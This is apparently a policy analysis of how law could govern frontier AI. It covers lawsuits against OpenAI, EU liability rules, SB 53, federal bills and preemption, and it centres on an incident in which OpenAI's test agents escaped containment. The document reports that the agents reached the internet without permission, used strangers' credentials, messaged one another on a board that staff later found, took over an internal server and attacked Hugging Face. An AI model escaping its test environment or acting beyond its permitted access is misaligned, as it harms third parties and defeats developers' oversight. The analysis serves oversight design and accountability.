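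The nonprofit's suit rests on a narrower theory that is harder to prove. California's computer crime law forbids accessing someone else's computer "knowingly and without permission". The nonprofit also relies on a state law, in force since 1 January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Even so, the nonprofit has to show that OpenAI itself acted knowingly. The 2026 law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit.

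The nonprofit says its own injury was the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED the suit was "completely without merit".

Florida's suit began before the Hugging Face attack and mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including suicides and mass shootings. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes it as the first by an American state against the company. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state asked for much more in September, seeking a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. A judge can issue such an order long before a trial. If Florida gets the injunction, OpenAI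 will be under something close to a duty to pause, which no American AI statute contains, but the order will apply only in this case and last until the court decides otherwise.

The eight states suing OpenAI are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general, all but one Republican, argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win users' trust and then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that a similar strategy won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

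Other authorities are still at the stage of asking questions:

- On 3 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the hack until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).
- On 24 August, Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is looking for breaches of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws.
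- By 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

All the state suits depend on state law, which Congress could displace. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt state laws on AI risks and argued that states must be able to use their existing laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A federal law that preempted only AI-specific statutes would not affect these suits, but a broader one could end them.

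### Product liability in the EU

The EU is about to make it easier for consumers to sue over faulty AI. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

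Most claimants could still fail to prove that an AI model is defective, so the directive helps them in two ways. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

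The directive also has gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but excludes property and data used only for work. If a photographer's AI agent deleted their files, they could claim for family photographs but not for a client's pictures. A research model that never reaches the market, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, is probably outside the directive altogether.

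A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these claimants. The Commission's September 2022 draft covered fault-based claims, including those brought by companies and those over discrimination. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's breach of duty had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an AI agent must therefore rely on ordinary national negligence law, without that help in proving their case.

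### Delay, proof and secrecy

Lawsuits can start quickly but often take years to finish. Santa Clara County in California sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000, and other local governments joined it. They won on a public nuisance theory, like the one Bonta is using, but the case ended only in 2019, with a settlement of $305 million. A suit against OpenAI that took as long would end in 2045. Early orders to preserve evidence, hand over documents or stop a dangerous practice are therefore more useful than the final judgment for holding firms to account until rules apply.

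Cause will be hard to prove when someone who has confided in a chatbot dies by suicide, because the company can point to illness, family circumstances and other factors. It would be easier to prove in the Hugging Face attack, because there are detailed logs on both sides and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible. A plaintiff suing for negligence would still have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack. A company's own safety framework could help, because it records which precautions the company thought necessary.

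The public may also learn very little from private lawsuits. Companies often settle on condition that the victim keeps quiet, and courts can seal the documents that the two sides exchange. The next victim then has to discover the same defect again. Suits by attorneys general are usually more open. The public learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control from California's complaint, months before any trial. Legislators can also restrict secrecy, as Florida did in 1990 when it barred courts from concealing a public hazard.

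### Will insurers cover AI?

An insurer can make liability affect firms' behavior before an accident by inspecting their safeguards, charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them. In the earlier example, an insurer that had to pay the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million a year. A firm would buy the $50 million safeguard if the insurer then dropped that charge.

Many insurers are instead limiting their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. Some insurers have sought broader exclusions. They have few past claims to base prices on, and they fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once, which could bankrupt even an insurer able to absorb a single large loss.

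The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the harm in the $10 billion example. An insurance exclusion does not cancel a firm's liability. A rich developer without insurance has to pay from its own funds, which may make it more careful, but a small company that uses the developer's model may have no money to pay, and then the victim bears the loss.

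Specialist insurers have begun to offer AI policies, some of which require the customer to pass technical tests first. Lawmakers could enlarge this market by making cover compulsory, as Congress did for nuclear reactors in 1957. They would have to start with an amount that insurers were willing to provide, which for reactors was $60 million.

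## Can old promises and temporary permissions be made enforceable?

A regulator can attach rules to a temporary permission and enforce them from the first day, as Britain did with payday lenders in 2014. Published promises are harder to enforce. Several laws let officials act against a company that breaks a promise, but most of these laws also let the company replace the promise with a weaker one if it does so openly.

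### Britain's interim permissions

On 1 April 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over consumer credit, including payday loans and car finance, from the Office of Fair Trading, which was closing. The change trebled the number of firms the FCA supervised, according to FLA's *FCA Regulation*, a page from a lenders' trade body. The FCA could not examine all the newcomers in advance, so it offered existing licence holders an "interim permission", and about 50,000 firms took one. The scheme had four main parts:

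- A licensed firm registered before 1 April and paid £350, or £150 if it was a sole trader, according to the FCA's guide.
- From that day it had to follow the FCA's general principles and many of its detailed rules. Forster, in *Diane Forster looks at what consumer credit firms need to do*, notes that some parts of the new regime did not apply until the firm had full authorisation.
- The firm had until 1 April 2016 to apply for full authorisation, or for a "limited permission" with lighter rules if its business was low-risk, as Regulation Tomorrow (2014) explains.
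- Trading without any permission was a criminal offence, the law firm CMS warned.

The FCA did not vet firms before they registered, so bad lenders could keep lending at first. But the FCA could now fine them, restrict their business or refuse the authorisation they would soon need. Wonga, the best-known payday lender, had been lending without properly checking that borrowers could repay. In October 2014, while it still had only an interim permission, it agreed with the FCA to write off about £220 million owed by 330,000 customers.

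From January 2015 the FCA also capped the cost of payday loans at 0.8% a day, so £100 borrowed for 30 days could cost at most £24 in interest. Parliament had ordered the cap separately, and the FCA could have imposed it under any licensing scheme. The interim permission mattered more in Wonga's case, because it gave the FCA power over a lender it had not yet examined.

Some firms missed the deadline to register. The FCA wrote to licence holders that had not registered, and many of those that called back had held several licences and deliberately let some lapse. Others may never have received the FCA's notices, according to Motor Finance Online. Those firms could have been breaking the criminal law by continuing to trade.

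### Crypto firms in the EU

The EU's transition for crypto firms gave customers less protection. Since 30 December 2024, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required exchanges and similar businesses to get authorisation. Firms already operating legally could continue until 1 July 2026, or until a regulator decided on their application if that came sooner, according to Digital Watch's *Unlicensed crypto exchanges to be barred from EU under MiCA rules*.

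Each government chose whether to allow this transitional period, as PayTechLaw's *They are not kidding* explains. The Netherlands allowed six months, Germany 12 and France the full 18. During that period firms followed their old national rules, so a customer's protection depended on where the firm was based. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA issues a public statement reminding unauthorised CASPs of MiCA transitional period* (2026) passed on a warning from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, that clients of unauthorised firms do not have MiCA's safeguards, including those for their assets.

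A week before the deadline, about 210 of more than 1,200 previously registered firms had authorisation, according to a count by the data firm Kaiko cited in *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers* (Lambert, 2026). Ten jurisdictions had issued no licences. Some of the remaining firms had probably closed or never had many customers, so the count doesn't measure how many people were affected. But ESMA (2026) indicated that the firms without authorisation could include significant providers. It told unauthorised firms to stop taking new clients at once, stop advertising and wind down their EU business, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A pending application did not entitle a firm to continue.

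Firms could also look for a lenient regulator, because an authorisation from one country is valid throughout the EU. In July 2025 an ESMA review found that Malta had authorised a crypto firm before resolving some material problems with its application.

Britain attached new rules to its temporary permissions, while the EU mostly gave crypto firms more time under the old rules. The EU is looser still with high-risk AI, because makers of systems already on sale don't have to register or accept interim duties, and most of them have no final deadline. A temporary permission for frontier models would also need an authority that could withdraw it, and the United States does not have one.

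### Consumer law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their decisions. The law applies to promises a company had no duty to make, and the FTC has used it against many companies that broke their own privacy policies.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It obtains an order instead, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy. When the FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated the order, the company paid $5 billion.

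States have similar laws, and some allow penalties for a first violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2026). The *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that the state's Unfair Competition Law is deliberately worded broadly to cover new kinds of deception. In the November suit under that law, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies despite its public assurances. If the court agrees, a voluntary safety promise will have become enforceable without an AI statute.

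Consumer law works less well for promises about catastrophes. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may never have read the developer's policy on biological weapons, so a court could find that the policy did not affect the purchase. The law also does little to stop a company from openly revising a promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, an educational company that had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. That precedent protects people who relied on the old promise when they handed over their data. It would be hard to extend to a promise to pause training, which concerns models the company has not yet built.

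### California's rule on published frameworks

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is more direct, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the internal use of models, but does not set how strict the developer's approach must be. A separate provision bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

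The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking this law with several releases.

| Release in 2026 | Allegation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | The model's "High" cybersecurity rating required misalignment safeguards that OpenAI did not apply | The safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June; GPT-5.6, July; GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI did not publish the risk tiers that its framework calls for | It is confident that it complied, and its main safety work follows a different framework |

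The February dispute depends on how to read wording that OpenAI called ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, calling the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He summarised the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

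The later allegation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53, promising to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety documents for all three releases contain no such tiers. OpenAI did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

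If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have broken SB 53's separate rule on publishing summaries of risk assessments. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its published evaluations cover most of the same dangers, though that would not explain the missing category.

After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI also told Fortune (2026) that a model involved appeared to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before development can continue.

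No authority had announced a finding on any of these claims by early December. In February, California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating. During its later investigation of the Hugging Face attack, his office subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If a court found that the three later releases each involved one violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

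### The EU code of practice

In the EU, a developer's legal duties come from the AI Act, and the code of practice for general-purpose models is one way to meet them. A company signs whole chapters, so it cannot remove individual commitments as platforms did with the disinformation code. The safety chapter requires each signatory to write its own framework, with risk tiers and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

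A company can leave the code, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would still apply to its most advanced models. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company therefore gains less by dropping a promise than it would under SB 53, which imposes no general duty to reduce risk apart from the framework.

The AI Office can challenge a signatory whose criteria are too lax, but it had not publicly done so by late November.

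### OpenAI's agreement with California

California obtained its most detailed promises from OpenAI because the state could object to the company's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorney general supervises charitable assets in California. In October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, he agreed not to object if the company accepted a list of conditions. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar commitments after a review of more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

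The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
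- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a change of control or of the corporation's mission.
- A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The agreement is the closest thing to an enforceable power to stop a release, but that power belongs to a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit. The committee is required to have this authority but not to use it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for model delays twice and met no resistance. The group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

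The agreement doesn't list any fines. If OpenAI broke it, the attorney general would probably have to ask the court to order compliance. Few other developers would have to accept such terms, because most did not start as charities and do not need a state's consent to restructure.

### Can companies weaken their promises first?

If only written promises bind a company, its lawyers have a reason to write fewer of them, in vaguer language. OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that this has happened. Not For Private Gain compared them and found that the Frontier Governance Framework, the one written for SB 53 and the EU code, is narrower in several ways:

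| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | Work with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such assignment |
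| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly covers models released to outsiders |

A regulator could prove that OpenAI failed to work with outside experts, but could hardly prove a violation where OpenAI says only that it "may" do something. Anthropic also keeps its more detailed policy separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53. OpenAI's newer document is broader in one respect, because it adds loss of control, the category at the centre of the September allegation. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

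SB 53 can still apply in some ways to a promise made in a separate document. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it was not, the attorney general could act on that claim. He could also argue that this older document is itself a "frontier AI framework", which the law defines broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

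The laws differ more in how they treat a company that changes its promise openly.

| Source of the duty | Can the company weaken its promise? | What still applies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Yes, for the future | The ban on deception |
| SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days | The duty to have a framework on the ten subjects |
| EU code | Yes, by revising its framework or leaving the code | The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
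| OpenAI's agreement | Not without the state's consent, though the committee's powers are less secure | The rest of the agreement |

SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a change to a company's framework, and the company can publish its justification after the change has taken effect. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the "material modification" that triggers the duty to explain, so a company could argue that a series of small edits was never material. The duty still makes it harder to weaken a framework in secret.

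OpenAI's agreement has a smaller loophole. It says the safety committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but it also requires advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that it only has to give notice. The state could reply that removing the power would break the first promise, and a court would have to decide.

A legislature could instead freeze companies' promises as they stood on a given date, as the American audit regulator did with auditing standards in 2003. But a frozen framework could soon become outdated. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, and the framework contained no specific safeguards for a model with critical capabilities. OpenAI then rated Astra critical for cybersecurity and had to devise safeguards as it went along. A ban on all changes would have left that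 gap in place, so a freeze would have to let companies add protections but not remove them. But some revisions do both, as Anthropic's did when it dropped its promise to pause and added external review.

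## What would close the gap for frontier AI?

Congress is unlikely to close the gap before 2029. Three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026, but most duties in the strongest one would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. In the meantime, developers could be required to report any AI agent that escapes their control, follow their published safety frameworks, and obey an emergency order to stop a dangerous test. State laws would also have to stay in force until someone can enforce the federal duties that replace them.

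### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
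|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How a release can be stopped | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | The developer does not get the approval it needs | The government blocks a dangerous model |
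| Distinctive feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | A licence for each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal that would put government staff inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release. It would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, could limit how quickly a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

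Private verifiers have some advantages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* argues that industry specialists have more capacity than the government, and that licensing them avoids writing technical standards into law. But under the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, which could compromise the verifier's independence. The bill's drafters evidently saw this risk, because they asked Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

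The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories, but warns that a check before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Government testing is the better choice for so few companies, but only if Congress pays for the staff when it makes testing mandatory. Otherwise, either models will wait in a queue or officials will approve them without examining them properly.

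*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. An order to stop a model is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out. Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board, but opponents blocked his bill in September. The main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation was that OpenAI had to agree to the questions. A permanent board that chose its own questions, as the NTSB does after a train crash, would have avoided that problem.

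### The 18-month wait

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Unless it acts within weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, so passage in July 2027 would be quick. If the SAFE AI Act passed then, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, when a new presidential term starts. The officials who first enforced the law might be new to their jobs or serve a president who had campaigned against it.

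The SAFE AI Act would allow eighteen months, which is a long time in an industry where OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the SEC half as long, 270 days, to confirm that the new audit regulator was ready.

A shorter deadline might not help. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new official 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for verifiers, and criteria for when a model or framework has changed substantially. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill created the post in a single line of its definitions. If the bill had passed on 1 July 2027, the rules would have been due on 28 December. But the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks was at least 13 months late by November 2026, and the same delay would push the AI rules to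 late January 2029, about when the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin anyway.

Congress could start each duty as soon as it is practical. The dates below are estimates for a law passed in July 2027.

| Duty | What has to exist first | Feasible start |
|---|---|---|
| Obey an emergency order | An official who can make the legal finding | July 2027 |
| Report incidents | A short list of triggers and a secure way to send reports | August 2027 |
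| Follow the published framework | Nothing new for developers that already have one | August 2027 |
| Undergo an independent audit | Auditors with access to confidential records | January 2028, when Illinois's audits start |
| Pass government tests | Written standards, trained staff and secure access to models | January 2029 |

The SAFE AI Act already takes this approach to emergencies. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt almost immediately. The sponsors describe this as a "targeted" power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

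The July FRONTIER Act shows how such a power could work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
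3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

The government can already restrict some models without a new law. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them after a standoff. Export law is poorly suited to AI emergencies because its purpose is to control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. It would have been an awkward way to stop OpenAI's agents, which ran inside the company. The July bill would have made its own procedure the only way for federal officials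 to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. This would have given developers a hearing but left the government less free to improvise.

### How preemption can open a gap

A federal AI law could leave the public with less protection at first. Suppose Congress passes a law in July 2027 that cancels the state laws on frontier AI immediately but doesn't impose its own duties until January 2029. For 18 months, no American statute would require a developer to publish a safety framework or report a serious AI incident. California's duties would end, New York's 72-hour reporting rule would end after six months in force, and Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never happen.

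The gap depends on what triggers preemption.

| When state duties end | Federal duties start in January 2029 | Federal duties slip to January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| On passage, July 2027 | 18 months with neither | 30 months with neither |
| On a fixed date, January 2029 | No gap | 12 months with neither |
| When the matching federal duty becomes enforceable | No gap | No gap |
| Never, if they are stronger | No gap | No gap |

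The third row needs only a short clause that keeps each state duty in force until a regulator or court can enforce the federal duty that replaces it. If federal incident reports were ready a year before federal audits, for example, California's reporting rule could end while Illinois's audit rule continued. The clause should also revive a state duty if a court strikes down the federal one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July bill, warns that the federal version could fail in court after displacing the state laws.

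Preemption has a legitimate purpose, since making a developer report the same event within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York duplicates paperwork without improving safety. Supporters of a single national standard could still have one under this clause, but only once it was working.

Proposals in Congress have changed quickly on this point:

- In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. If it had cancelled those laws on passage and taken 18 months to apply, half of the three years would have gone by without any duties.
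- In July, their FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. It was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws but preserved generally applicable ones, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably have continued.
- In September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
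- By December, none of the three main bills preempted stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Even a much better bill could do net harm if it ended state duties too early. Preemption may return during negotiations because it is the main thing supporters of stricter rules can offer to companies and to Republicans who want a national standard.

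### What California and the companies could do first

California can act without Congress, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The most useful amendment would remove the requirement that someone die or be injured before a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident. The July FRONTIER Act contained much of SB 53's language but left that condition out. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident required no actual harm.

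A second amendment could require audits. SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, notes that California depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has already written an audit requirement that California could copy.

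An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year before most of the SAFE AI Act's duties could. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

Others want the industry to create a standards body. Hashim and colleagues note that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Under the September accord, the companies are already due to write minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. A permanent body could update these standards and give every auditor the same test.

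Offshore drilling shows both the use and the danger of such a body. The industry had written a safety standard that the regulator could adopt whole after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but before then the regulator had put off making it compulsory for well over a decade. An AI standards body would be a better bridge to mandatory oversight if its standards were public, people from outside the industry had votes, and a regulator could make the standards binding on a set date. Without that last condition, the industry would still be regulating itself, only in a more organised way.

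### A bridge for each kind of gap

Closing all three kinds of gap takes more than one mechanism. Reporting an incident does not restore a safeguard that a company has dropped, and a company's promise does not help with an event it never covered.

| Gap | Current example | Bridging mechanism | Who could create it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Developers may add protections to a published framework but need a regulator's approval to remove any | California, by amending SB 53 |
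| Delay | Most federal duties wait until 2029 | Early incident reports, emergency orders and state laws that last until federal duties work | Congress, in the same bill |
| Coverage | SB 53 does not require a report on the Hugging Face attack | Reporting triggers that need no injury, with general liability for whatever they still miss | California for the triggers; courts already apply general liability |

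The withdrawal mechanism is the most intrusive. Unlike a complete freeze, an approval rule lets a company replace a bad safeguard with a better one. But it gives a regulator power over companies' commitments, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide how strict its commitments are. Companies might respond by promising less in the first place, so the law would also need a minimum standard for each part of a framework.

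Liability is a useful last resort for events that nobody listed in advance, but it cannot make a developer pay for damages that exceed its assets. Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, a company like Hugging Face would at least not have to rely on laws written for human hackers after an attack by AI agents.

### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

Suppose a combination of these rules had applied in May 2026. OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives that deadline for the July FRONTIER Act. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department and to any state attorneys general who asked for it. Government evaluators would have worked inside OpenAI, as under the SAFE AI Act, and the Commerce Secretary could have issued emergency orders.

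| What OpenAI's staff saw | Report due | Time before the attack on 11 July | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent reaches the internet without permission | About the end of May | About six weeks | Evaluators can ask questions and warn the Secretary |
| 27 June: an alert leads staff to the agents' messages | 30 June | 11 days | The same, with more evidence |
| 5 July: agents have taken over an internal server | 8 July | 3 days | The best case for an emergency order, but a doubtful one |
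| 20 July: the agents' activity is linked to Hugging Face | 23 July | Too late | Penalties, and a damages claim by Hugging Face |

Only the May report could have changed the outcome. It would have given officials about six weeks to ask why a test meant to run offline had reached the internet. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board when they restarted the tests in July, and a legal deadline would have given the staff who saw it a reason to tell them. Someone would still have had to recognise the event as a loss of control, which is easier if the law lists clear triggers, such as an agent reaching a network it was told not to use.

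The July report would have left officials only two full working days to persuade the Secretary to act, and the Secretary might not have had the power to do so. The July FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Agents that had taken over a software server at their own developer did not obviously threaten harm on that scale. Even if Congress fixed the reporting threshold, the power to stop a test could still depend on the same high threshold that made SB 53 irrelevant.

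A narrower order would fit this case better. If agents escape a test, a regulator could stop that test for perhaps 14 days, or until the developer shows that it has repaired the containment. The threshold for issuing the order could be low because it would disrupt little. In this case, it would have stopped only OpenAI's hacking tests and left its products on sale. On 3 August, three weeks after the attack, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI for roughly this, though they had no specific power to require it.

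Whether a federal bill covers internal use also matters. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a licence required only before release would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would have covered it. The evaluators might still have approved the model, because the problem lay as much in the test environment as in the model. Having them stay at the company would probably have been more useful than their initial test.

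So officials would probably have known by early June, but they would have had a power clearly strong enough to stop the tests only if Congress had added the narrower order. Hugging Face could also have received a warning if the agents' use of strangers' credentials on its platform on 26 May had been discovered at the time. It is less certain that anyone would have acted, because OpenAI's on-call staff, who understood more about the tests than any official would have, advised in June that the tests need not stop.

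### Objections to temporary rules

**Rules written too early may entrench bad practice.** Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verifiers, wrote in an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won’t work." The history of auditing supports him, since standards that the American regulator adopted as "interim" in 2003 were still partly in force two decades later. The objection is strong against technical requirements, such as a particular test for dangerous abilities, but weak against a duty to report that an agent has escaped, because people can report an escape without knowing the best way to contain an agent. Early rules should therefore cover reporting and access, and leave methods to standards that a regulator can revise.

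**Large companies may use the rules to keep out competitors.** They can afford auditors and lawyers that a new rival cannot. The July FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid this by giving the heaviest duties to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That would have protected small companies, but it would also have exempted a developer with $3 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending from independent verification. Spending is a better guide to danger than revenue because a model can be dangerous before its release, when it earns nothing.

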